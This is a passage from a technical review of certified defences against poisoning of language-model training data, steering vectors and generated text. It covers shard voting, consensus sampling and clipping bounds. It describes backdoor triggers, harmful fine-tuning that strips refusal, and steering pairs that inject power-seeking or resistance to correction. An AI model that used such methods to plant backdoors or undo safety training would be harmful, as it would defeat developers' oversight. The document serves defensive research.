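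Wang and colleagues gave each shard model randomly altered copies of its training images, a standard way to get more out of limited data. On CIFAR-10, this let the models reach similar accuracy with half as many images. The vote could then use twice as many shards, which roughly doubled the number of changes to the training data it could withstand at the same certified accuracy. On road signs, that number more than tripled.

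One nearest-neighbour defence seemed to beat voting when the required accuracy was low. It measured distances between images using outlines and edges instead of raw pixels. Voting became about as robust when the shard models used the same features. The apparent advantage came from prior knowledge about images, which had lowered *n*.

### How many examples a safety behaviour needs

Suya and colleagues point out that *n* is usually unknown and hard to estimate. For safety behaviour, *n* depends heavily on what the model has already learned. Fine-tuning on 700 to 1,000 curated examples was enough to make reasoning models much safer, but those experiments were not designed to find the minimum number.

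*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports the lowest figure. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then fine-tuned them again on one example of a refusal. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Originally | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
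| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models had learned to refuse before the experiment, so the single example restored an existing behaviour. Teaching refusal to a model that has never had safety training would presumably take more examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the parameter changes that restore safety lie in a few directions and are almost opposite to the changes that harmful training produces. This may explain why one example works so well.

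A repair set with one example has no protection against poisoning, because whoever controls that example controls the repair. The researchers selected the example from 256 candidates, so an attacker could also try to influence the candidates or the selection. A developer who wants a certificate should use many examples, even where one would be enough for the repair, so that the set can be divided into shards.

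Refusal is also easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues compromised a GPT model with ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which a few harmful examples disproportionately increased harmful compliance.

Poisoned examples can look harmless. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including versions of Gemini and GPT, by training them on data that contained no harmful requests. A reviewer who looks only for harmful content would miss such an attack.

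In most of these experiments, one party chose the whole fine-tuning dataset, which is a more powerful attack than poisoning a small part of someone else's data. But when Zhang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into datasets for writing database queries and solving maths problems, the three models still complied with more than 93% of harmful requests.

### The attacker's examples become more efficient too

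Stronger pretrained models should make small datasets easier to protect, because they need fewer examples. On Wu and Wei's truthfulness task, the number of labels needed to get halfway to the best achievable error fell from about 8,200 to 240 as models grew. If that accuracy were good enough, 10,000 labels could train only one of the smaller models, which gives no certificate, but could train 41 of the larger ones on separate shards, for a certified radius of up to 20.

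But a model that learns quickly from the developer's examples can also learn quickly from the attacker's. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

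The same pattern held in fine-tuning. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the language switch needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on how much the settings let each example change the model.

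When the number of poisoned examples an attack needs barely changes with dataset size, a larger dataset is easier to defend, provided the defender splits it. Suppose a yes-or-no safety decision takes *n* = 100 examples to learn. A dataset of 100,000 could then support 1,000 shards and withstand up to 500 changes, well above the 90 that were enough against ordinary fine-tuning. With 10,000 examples the limit is 50, and with 1,000 it is 5. Small safety datasets therefore can't withstand 90 changes unless *n* is very low.

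More sample-efficient learning doesn't weaken the certificate, which already assumes that one poisoned example can fully control the model trained on its shard. But a model that learns a trigger from one or two examples would lose the extra, uncertified protection that Wang and Feizi saw with sixteen shards.

Adding clean data without splitting can increase misaligned behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. After training on this data alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same rate as before training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the dataset, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the original model's.

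Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast between examples with and without the trigger helps the model associate the bad behaviour with the trigger. If every example contains the trigger, the data doesn't show that the behaviour depends on it. In another experiment, they kept the same 5,000 poisoned examples and added up to 100,000 clean ones, and a backdoor went from never working to working 72% of the time, though a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. A developer who tests suspicious data by training on it separately could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

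The 250-document result may not extend to more complicated behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) measured backdoors in models that act as agents, after those models had gone through further training. When poison made up 0.0005% or 0.01% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The 0.0005% dose is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.1%, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts when the model had 32 attempts at each. These results come from single training runs, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

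The share of poisoned data still matters for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text, and found that the loss grew as a power of the poisoned share. A developer can reduce this kind of damage by adding clean data, but should not expect this to work against a backdoor.

### Counting contributors instead of examples

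All these figures count examples, but an attacker often gains control of a person, an account or a supplier. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied whether this is practical less than they have studied the poisoning of public web pages. If five annotators write 100 examples each, one dishonest annotator can poison 100 of the 500. A certificate for ten changed examples therefore can't guarantee protection against even one dishonest annotator.

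Against dishonest annotators, the dataset effectively has *N* = 5. The developer can put each annotator's work in its own shard and train five models. If the models vote unanimously, the result tolerates two dishonest annotators, however many examples they alter. If one model needs 200 examples, each shard has to combine two annotators' work, which leaves two usable shards and tolerates at most one dishonest annotator.

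With more annotators, the number of dishonest ones a vote can tolerate depends heavily on how the developer splits the data. Suppose 250 annotators each label 20 prompts, the prompts are trustworthy, and the developer trains 50 models, each on a separate shard of 100 examples. If the developer assigns prompts to shards at random, one annotator's labels may end up in 20 shards. A unanimous vote tolerates 25 altered labels, so it covers only one dishonest annotator. If the developer instead keeps each annotator's labels together, with five annotators per shard, a unanimous vote tolerates 25 dishonest annotators.

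Putting all of a contributor's examples in the same shard can make the shard models less accurate, because annotators have different habits and may work on different topics. Assigning prompts to annotators at random reduces the difference in topics. The developer also has to know who contributed what, because an attacker who can open 30 accounts can spread poison over as many shards as before.

The right unit to count may be larger than a person. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company managed the annotators behind most of the comparisons. *N* is in the thousands if the attacker is one dishonest annotator, but if the attacker can alter everything the company delivers, most of the dataset counts as a single contribution and no vote can outweigh it. The same applies when one language model writes all the examples, as often happens with steering pairs and refusal data. A developer could have several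 independently trained models write the data and keep each model's output in separate shards, but with three models the defence would still tolerate only one compromised model.

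## Can a certificate cover generated text?

The limits in the previous section apply to models that choose one label from a short list, such as "harmful" or "harmless". A chatbot instead writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If poisoning changes the first word of an answer from "Sorry" to "Sure", the rest of the answer can change too.

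Treating every possible answer as a separate label does not solve the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token answers. Twenty shard models might all refuse a request in slightly different words, and each wording would get one vote. No answer would have a lead, so the certified radius would be zero even though every model refused.

Ghitu and Wicker separate two guarantees, stability and validity. Suppose a model asked about cleaning products answers, "Never mix bleach with ammonia." Stability with a radius of 3 means that no three changes to the training data can alter any token of this answer, even to turn "Never" into "Don't". Validity concerns one specified harmful output, such as "Mix bleach with ammonia." If validity holds with a radius of 6, no six changes can make the model produce that text, although they might change the wording of the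 warning. For the same vote, the validity radius is at least as large as the stability radius, because the attacker needs one particular result rather than any change.

### Counting the votes behind one harmful word

Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, trains one model per shard, and the models vote on each token. To certify validity, the method calculates how many votes an attacker would have to change to make a chosen token win.

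Suppose 20 shard models vote on the first word of the reply to a request for nerve-agent instructions. Nine vote for "Sorry", seven for "I", three for "As" and one for "Sure". The attacker wants "Sure", which loses all ties.

| Shards changed | Sorry | I | As | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

An attacker needs at least six changes to make "Sure" win, so its validity radius is 5. The smallest attack moves votes to "Sure" from "Sorry" until "Sorry" is level with "I", and then from both. Comparing "Sure" only with the leader, "Sorry", would give too low a figure of about four changes, which bring both words to five votes but leave "I" with seven. The stability radius is only 1, because two changes can make "I" the winner.

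Disagreement among harmless answers makes the attack easier. If all 20 models vote for "Sorry", the attacker needs 11 changes to make "Sure" win. If the models split evenly among four harmless openings, five changes are enough, because each opening starts with only five votes. A developer can therefore get a larger radius by training the models to refuse in the same words.

### From one token to a whole answer

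After each vote, the system adds the winning token to every model's context, and the models vote on the next one. An answer's stability radius is the smallest radius among its tokens. This holds even though each token can affect later votes. If the attacker cannot change the first token, the unpoisoned models get the same context for the second, so their recorded votes still apply. The same reasoning applies to each later token.

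To certify validity, the developer puts the start of the harmful text into the context and checks whether the next harmful token could win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius over all the tokens. This is more cautious than necessary if the aim is only to prevent one exact sentence, because the attacker has to win the vote for every token in it and so needs more changes than the largest radius. If the tokens of a harmful sentence have radii of 5, 2 and 8, the attacker needs at least nine changes to produce all of it.

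Like training, the choice of tokens has to be reproducible. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, as did Ghitu and Wicker's preference experiments, with the randomness set low. A developer who wants a strict guarantee has to either fix the random seed independently of the training data or always take each model's most likely token.

Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one vote before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker also tried voting on phrases of five tokens, which cuts the number of voting rounds for validity to a fifth. The guarantees were similar to those for single tokens. With much longer phrases, the models' wordings would differ more and the votes would be split among too many different phrases.

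Later phrases were more robust than earlier ones. Many of the models' answers ended in the same standard refusal, so the votes agreed. Ghitu and Wicker say having little data per shard strengthens this effect. Some of the robustness may therefore come from models that have learned little beyond the standard refusal.

### Five hundred models choosing a tool

The largest certificates came from an experiment on agents, which are models that call external software tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, on each shard. The copies then voted on which tool call to make. Any other valid tool call counted as harmful, so the certificate covered every switch to a different tool.

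The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training data, and the highest possible was 250. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training and deploying all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. With enough hardware to run every model at once, an answer would again take 0.3 seconds.

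Another version reduced compute by freezing the first 13 layers and training only the last three. The frozen layers are the same in every model, so they need to run only once per token. Freezing them made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

A radius of 249 requires almost all of the 500 models to agree, yet the vote was wrong on a third of the prompts. Some wrong tool calls may therefore have very large radii. Ghitu and Wicker report accuracy and radius separately, so the share of prompts that were both correct and certified at 249 changes could be anywhere from 17% to 67%.

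The models' agreement also cannot come from the shards alone. A shard of 100 examples can include at most 100 of the 150 tools, so at least 50 of the tools each model chose from were missing from its fine-tuning data. Much of the agreement probably came from the pretrained model that all 500 models started from. The certificate assumes that this pretrained model is clean.

At 100 examples per shard, a dataset of 1,000 supports ten shards. Even a unanimous vote would then have a radius of only 5 if ties favour the original answer and 4 if they do not. This is still about 0.5% of the data, but the attacker needs only five or six examples instead of about 250. A set of 128 steering pairs would fill one shard and give no certificate. A safety task that takes fewer examples to learn than tool-calling would allow more shards, though accuracy of 67% suggests that 100 examples were already few for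 tool-calling.

### Twenty models trained on preferences

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the method on safety data, using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ghitu and Wicker split the dataset into 20 shards and trained a model on each by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred answers without training a separate reward model. They repeated this with OLMo 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 4B.

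For validity, the harmful target was the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answer. The first token has its own measure because many jailbreaks work by changing the opening of an answer from a refusal to an agreement. These are the results for Gemma.

| First token certified, by number of changes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, ordinary vote | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
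| Stability, run-off vote | 100% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Stability, many prompts together | 88.4% | 72.9% | 54.4% | 31.6% | 9.4% |
| Validity, one prompt | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
| Validity, many prompts together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |

| Average certified length in tokens, by number of changes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, ordinary vote | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
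| Stability, run-off vote | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Stability, many prompts together | 7.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Validity, one prompt | 20.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Validity, many prompts together | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 21.5 |

The other two models did better at nine changes. Under an ordinary vote, first-token stability was 45.5% for OLMo and 22.5% for Qwen, and single-prompt validity was 54.8% for OLMo and 38.6% for Qwen.

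Against a single changed comparison, an ordinary vote guarantees stability for only about the first six tokens of Gemma's answers, which is a few words. The validity guarantee covers about 20 tokens against one change and eight tokens against nine changes.

The run-off vote, which adds a second round between the two leading tokens, helps far more here than it did with photographs, but its real advantage may be slightly smaller than the table shows. With the run-off, all three models scored exactly 100% at one change, although the ordinary vote left between 5% and 14% of first tokens unprotected. The figures in *Run-Off Election* are one higher than the certified radius. If Ghitu and Wicker did not adjust for this, the first column describes protection against zero changes and the last against eight.

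In the reported figures for seven and nine changes, run-off voting guaranteed that the first token would stay the same on more prompts than ordinary voting could protect against one chosen harmful token. This guarantee also stops an attacker from making the token harmful, so a validity certificate designed for run-off voting should do better than the one in the table for the same numbers of changes.

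Twenty shards can withstand at most ten changes if ties favour the original answer and nine if they do not. The public release of HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training comparisons. If the experiment used them all, nine changes are 0.006% of the data. Reversing a comparison counts as two changes, so nine changes cover only four reversals.

The share is much smaller than in the tool-calling experiment because each shard holds about 8,000 comparisons instead of 100. A preference dataset of 1,000 would fill an eighth of one such shard. Ghitu and Wicker did not look for the smallest shard that works, so preference training may work with smaller shards. Looking inside the shard models, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues do for flipped labels, could also raise the maximum share, but their method covers classifiers, not generated text.

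### Several prompts at once

The rows for "many prompts together" use a collective certificate, which Ghitu and Wicker adapted from Chen and colleagues' work on classifiers. Their motivating example is a user who receives dangerous advice and asks, "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the second answer is harmful too, so they argue that the attacker has to spread the budget over both replies.

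A poisoned shard model can vote for the reply the attacker wants on every prompt, so the attacker does not have to divide the budget between replies. Changing several replies is harder than changing one only when the prompts depend on different shards. Suppose "Sorry" beats "Sure" by 12 votes to 8 on each of two prompts. Shards 1 to 12 vote for "Sorry" on the first prompt, and shards 9 to 20 do so on the second. Flipping either result takes three changed votes. Because shards 9 to 12 vote for "Sorry" on both prompts, poisoning any three of them flips both results.

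This is true whenever two prompts each have two candidate answers and a clear winner. The winning majorities always overlap enough for an attacker to flip both prompts with the budget needed for the harder one. The collective certificate can help when there are more prompts or more varied answers, but it gives no extra protection to the simplest form of the "Are you sure?" conversation.

The certificate also assumes that the attacker wants to change as many answers as possible. The experiments applied it to batches of 100 prompts. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer to one prompt can ignore the other 99, so only the certificate for that prompt matters.

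The collective validity figures are also hard to reconcile with the others. For Gemma at nine changes, considering many prompts together did not improve stability but raised validity from 26.2%, the single-prompt figure, to 95.5%. At 26.2%, an attacker who could choose nine shards separately for each prompt could flip the result for about 74% of prompts.

Suppose the attacker picks nine shards at random and uses them against every prompt. The hardest prompt that nine changes can flip has 17 votes for one safe token and none for the harmful one. Flipping it requires all nine shards to come from those 17, which happens 14.5% of the time. The random choice therefore flips at least 14.5% of the vulnerable prompts on average, or 10.7% of all prompts. The best choice flips at least as many, so the collective certificate could not exceed 89.3%.

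The same calculation also gives limits below the reported figures for OLMo and Qwen. The results might describe different sets of prompts, or the calculation might contain an error. The formula in Ghitu and Wicker's paper does not explain the discrepancy, because as printed it lets the attacker use only shards that already vote for the harmful token, while the accompanying proof excludes those shards. Until someone resolves this, the single-prompt figures are safer to rely on.

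### A measured attack far beyond the budget

Ghitu and Wicker also tested an existing backdoor attack. They altered 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured how much more often these models mentioned the subject than a model trained on clean data did.

The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 combinations of model, subject and randomness setting. For OLMo on the subject of Tesla, success fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with 20 shards. For Qwen on immigration, it fell from 40.5% to 2.9%.

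No certificate explains this improvement. If the dataset had 161,000 comparisons, the attacker altered about 16,000, or about 800 per shard, while the reported guarantees cover at most nine. Part of the improvement may come from the amount of training. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each shard model for only 250, so the shard models may have learned less from the data, including the backdoor. The experiment needed a control model trained on one shard for 250 steps. Voting could also help, since the backdoor may push the 20 models towards mentioning Tesla at different points in their answers, with too few doing so at any one point to win the vote.

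### One harmful sentence and its paraphrases

A validity certificate for "Mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover the paraphrase "Combine ammonia and bleach". If ten words in a set of dangerous instructions each have three interchangeable wordings, there are 59,049 versions. A developer could certify a list of them, and the radius for the list would be the smallest radius of any version on it. An attacker would then look for a version that is not on the list. Similarly, if a developer blocks "Sure" as the first word, the model can still begin with "Certainly" or "Here".

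A stability certificate guarantees that the answer cannot change, so it rules out every harmful paraphrase, but it holds for only a few tokens. For some safety behaviour, a developer could avoid the problem by certifying the decision to refuse instead of the text. Each shard model would first vote on whether to refuse, and if refusal won, the system would print a fixed message. An ordinary two-answer certificate would then rule out every harmful wording on requests that the vote refuses, but it would not protect the text of answers that the system allows.

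In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) take an approach that does cover all wordings. They assume that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which. The system draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and calculates the probability that each of the *k* models would have written it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. If it rejects *R* answers in a row, it declines to reply.

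Suppose a poisoned model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.9, while two clean models each give it with probability 0.0001. With *s* = 2, the system accepts the answer about once in every 3,000 times a model proposes it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of any harmful output is at most *R* times the average chance among the *s* safest models. The bound holds for any set of harmful outputs, so nobody has to list them.

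This fits shards well, although nobody designed it as a defence for them. With 20 shards, nine changes leave at least 11 models clean. If clean models give a harmful answer once in 100,000 times on average, the system with *R* = 10 does so at most once in 10,000. The bound on harm does not need a clean majority. With *s* = 5, it would still hold after 15 changes, well above the maximum for voting. An attacker who controls most of the models could still stop the system from answering, but that is an acceptable result for a dangerous request.

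It is a serious drawback for ordinary requests. The system can answer only if the clean models give similar probabilities to the same texts, and Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. If it fell by 10% with each token, less than 0.003% would remain after 100 tokens. In their test, which used images, one of three sources hid a secret number in its pictures, and the system never returned one of those pictures in 30 prompts. It declined 37% of the time with *R* = 1 and never with *R* = 4.

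*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for declining too often and for being vulnerable to models that collude. It proposes a version that never declines, because it returns one of the rejected answers if the rounds run out. This adds a term to the bound on harm, (1 − *Z*)^*R* multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is harmful, where *Z* measures the overlap and *R* is the number of rounds. The proof treats this term as negligible but also limits the number of rounds to the number of models. With 20 models, 20 rounds and an overlap of 0.001, the system would use the fallback 98% of the time. For long answers, the guarantee therefore almost disappears in the cases where the original method would have declined.

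### Training one model on the vote

Running 20 or 500 models for every answer is too expensive for most products. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use the models only to produce training data. They train one "teacher" model on each supplier's dataset and have the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts. They then train a fresh "student" model on those answers, and only the student is deployed.

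They object to budgets, including Ghitu and Wicker's, that count examples instead of contributors, so each teacher corresponds to a contributor, not a random shard. The simplest rule for combining teachers scores each token by the lowest probability any teacher gives it, so one teacher cannot promote a token on its own.

In one test, two datasets each taught a model to end its answers with a joke and to begin them with an unwanted word, which was different for each dataset. The student ended 301 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either word. Kalai and colleagues' method declined every request in the same test, because each model began its answers with a word the other would not use.

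The results are experimental and carry no certificate. Under a looser rule, which lets a token through if three of four teachers support it, one teacher trained on harmful medical advice led to 1 bad answer out of 80. Two such teachers led to 13, even though they could not meet the threshold on their own, so the threshold alone did not prevent bad answers. Narang and colleagues have not tested suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it.

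Shared behaviour can also be lost when the teachers word it differently. When one dataset introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the simplest rule kept the joke in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues raised this to 111 by counting similar short continuations as support for each other, using a separate model to measure similarity. The same idea might help a vote over shards when models refuse in different words, but any guarantee would then depend on the similarity model.

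A student model trained on the teachers' answers could in principle inherit a certificate. Suppose the prompts are trusted, student training is deterministic, and every answer the teachers write is stable against three changes to their training data. Those changes would then leave the student's training data, and therefore the student, exactly the same. The student would be protected on every future prompt while running as a single model. But the argument fails if even one answer among thousands is unstable. Discarding unstable answers does not fix this, because poisoning can change which answers look stable enough to keep.

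Generated text would be much easier to certify if the answers were short and standard. Going by Ghitu and Wicker's figures, few full-length answers would be stable against even one change, but a one-word verdict or a fixed refusal might be. A developer could start with a student model that learns only when to refuse.

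## What can be guaranteed about a steering vector?

To make a steering vector, the developer typically runs both answers in each contrast pair through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. The vector is the average activation for answers that show the behaviour minus the average for answers that don't. While the model writes, the developer multiplies the vector by a chosen steering strength and adds it to the activations at that layer.

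With *N* pairs, the vector *v* is also the average of the differences *d*ᵢ within the pairs:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ

A single extreme value can move an ordinary average by any amount. To move *v* by some amount, an attacker can change one difference by *N* times that amount. Someone who can edit stored activations could therefore set the vector to anything by altering a single pair. An attacker who can only write text has less freedom, because the activations of real text stay within some range, but a certificate can't rely on this unless that range is known.

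### What corrupted pairs do in practice

Anderson and colleagues corrupted steering data for three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B). They used six behaviours: seeking power, seeking wealth, survival instinct, short-sighted pursuit of reward, resistance to correction, and cooperation with other AI systems. They trained each vector on 800 pairs and tested it on 200 multiple-choice questions, measuring how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour. They set the steering strength using clean data and kept it fixed.

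Corrupting up to 10–20% of the pairs generally had little effect. Larger amounts could do serious damage, depending on the type of corruption. The last column shows the results of replacing the ordinary averages with a robust estimator by Lee and Valiant.

| Corruption | Change to the vector | Change in steering | With the Lee–Valiant estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters replace the text | Shorter, same direction | Small | Matches clean data up to 30% |
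| The two answers in a pair swap places | Much shorter, similar direction | Large above 20% | Close to clean data, except at 40% |
| Pairs for an opposed behaviour | Shorter and turned | Weakens the intended behaviour and favours the injected one | Mostly repairs both effects |
| Pairs for a related behaviour | Turned towards it | Inconsistent for the intended behaviour, but favours the injected one | Unreliable |

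Swapping the answers in some pairs mainly shortens the vector. Each swapped pair contributes −*d* instead of *d*, so swapping a share *p* of typical pairs leaves (1 − 2*p*)*v*. The vector keeps 60% of its length when 20% of the pairs are swapped, and 20% when 40% are swapped. The developer can largely undo the shortening by retuning the steering strength.

Replacing some of the pairs with pairs for another behaviour also turns the vector. The vectors for cooperating with other AIs and resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions. If those two vectors were equally long, replacing 20% of the cooperation pairs with resistance pairs would turn the cooperation vector by 13 degrees and shorten it by about a third. Replacing 40% would turn it by 42 degrees.

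The injected behaviour could be hard to notice. At moderate levels of corruption, the vector still produced the intended behaviour, and scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed. A developer who checked only these results might deploy a vector that also makes the model more power-seeking. In a minority of tests on Mistral and OLMo, though, the injected pairs failed to strengthen the behaviour they targeted.

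The 10–20% figure describes these particular attacks. None of them searched for the most damaging pairs, so a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

### Why robust averages come without a guarantee here

The Lee–Valiant estimator uses the ordinary average to locate the central part of the data. It then averages again, giving examples outside that part less weight the further away they are. This works when the corrupted examples are far from the rest. Pairs for a related behaviour overlap with the genuine ones, so the estimator can treat one kind as the other. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking pairs into wealth-seeking data, the estimator reduced the weight of genuine pairs and moved the vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary average had.

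Most of the other estimators tested did worse. These included median-of-means, which averages the data in groups and takes the median of the results, and a method that prunes extreme values in each coordinate. Most returned almost the same vector as the ordinary average. Quantum entropy scoring, a more elaborate method, often found no outliers. Applying the estimators to the differences within pairs, instead of to each set of answers separately, did not consistently improve the results.

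The strong theorems behind these methods assume well-behaved clean data, typically that clean examples follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If an attacker then replaces a fraction ε of the examples, an estimator can still find the true mean to within a distance of roughly ε in any number of dimensions *d*, provided it has on the order of *d*/ε² examples.

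The activations of a 7-billion-parameter model typically have 4,096 dimensions. At 10% corruption, the formula requires about 410,000 examples, roughly 500 times the 800 in these experiments. Even without an attacker, sampling noise would put the average of 800 such examples about √(4,096/800), or 2.3, from the true mean, much more than the error of about 0.1 that the theorem guarantees.

Anderson and colleagues repeated some tests with 8,068 training pairs and got similar results, so they concluded that small datasets are not the only problem. They suspect that non-Gaussian activations are another. But 8,068 is only about twice the number of dimensions and far below what the theorem requires. The estimators might do better with much more data, though few developers of steering vectors will have that much.

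### A bound from clipping

These theorems bound the distance to the true mean of a whole population, but a poisoning certificate only has to bound the distance to the vector that the clean dataset would have produced. This bound requires no assumption about how the clean data is distributed.

The following bound is an illustration worked out here from basic geometry, not a published result about steering. The developer picks a length *B* in advance, without looking at the untrusted pairs, and shrinks any difference longer than *B* to exactly that length. Replacing one pair can then change its difference by at most 2*B*, from one end of the permitted range to the other. Replacing *k* of *N* pairs moves the average by at most

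2*Bk*/*N*.

If five of 100 pairs are replaced, the vector moves by at most 0.1*B*. If the vector is 0.5*B* long, it can turn by at most about 12 degrees (the angle whose sine is 0.1/0.5), and its length stays between 0.4*B* and 0.6*B*. As with other certificates, the developer can calculate these bounds from the received data.

The assumed length of 0.5*B* matters a great deal. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared the lengths of pair differences and steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the behaviours easiest to steer. It was more than four times as long for the hardest, because the differences pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out. If *B* is the typical length of a difference, the vector is about 0.5*B* long for the easiest behaviours and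 less than 0.25*B* for the hardest.

| Share of pairs replaced | Largest turn if the vector is 0.5*B* long | Largest turn if it is 0.25*B* long |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2° | 5° |
| 5% | 12° | 24° |
| 10% | 24° | 53° |
| 20% | 53° | No limit |
| 25% | No limit | No limit |

Only the share of replaced pairs matters, so the number of replacements allowed for a given angle grows with the dataset, much like the *N*/*n* limit for classifiers. Five per cent is 40 pairs in a dataset of 800 but one pair in a dataset of 20.

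A twelve-degree turn is modest compared with the variation among vectors made from clean data. Braun found that, for most behaviours, a vector from 100 clean pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, which allows a difference of up to 26 degrees. Choosing different clean pairs may therefore turn the vector as much as the attacker could, although the attacker can choose the direction of the turn.

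As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a poisoning certificate for steering. The nearest result is a proposition in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026). It covers an attacker who swaps at most *m* words in each text, where each swap changes the word's numerical representation by at most ρ. If activations change at most *L* times as much as those representations, the vector moves by at most 2*Lm*ρ. The proposition assumes that such an *L* exists but does not calculate it, and it bounds only the change in the vector.

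Its advantage is that it allows edits to every pair. Such attacks are a realistic concern, and a budget counted in pairs does not cover them. In tests with 20 pairs, slight rewording produced vectors that still had their advertised effect, such as making text bold, but also led models to comply with 20–55% of harmful requests. The edits affected more than half the pairs on average, which is more than the clipping bound can cover.

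### A bound on the vector is not a bound on the answer

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested a defence that guarantees a property of the vector but not the model's behaviour. Adding a vector in one particular direction makes a model less likely to refuse. They estimated this direction from separate harmful and harmless prompts, then removed the part of the poisoned vector that lay along it. If those prompts are trustworthy, nothing remains along that direction, however many pairs the attacker changed. This removed about 82% of the extra harmful compliance on average. In five of the eight combinations of model and trait, compliance stayed above the level for a clean vector, even though the guarantee about the vector held.

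A small angle doesn't ensure a small effect on a particular prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tested 100 concepts and argue that vectors at nearly the same angle can have different effects. The small sideways part of a vector may carry other concepts that help or hinder the intended one, depending on the prompt. In their theory, a developer can estimate the size of this part but cannot tell from the activations whether it will help or hinder.

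A large angle between two steering vectors doesn't guarantee a large difference in their effects. Braun built vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The cosines between pairs of these vectors ranged from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and some even tended in opposite directions.

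Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects. Their main test added a random perpendicular vector of length 1, which may be tiny next to the steering vector. When they made the added vector as long as the steering vector, which turns the steering vector by 45 degrees, the model's next-token scores shifted 54–105% as much as they had under steering alone. Perpendicular changes of that size are clearly not harmless in general.

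### Guaranteeing the answer instead

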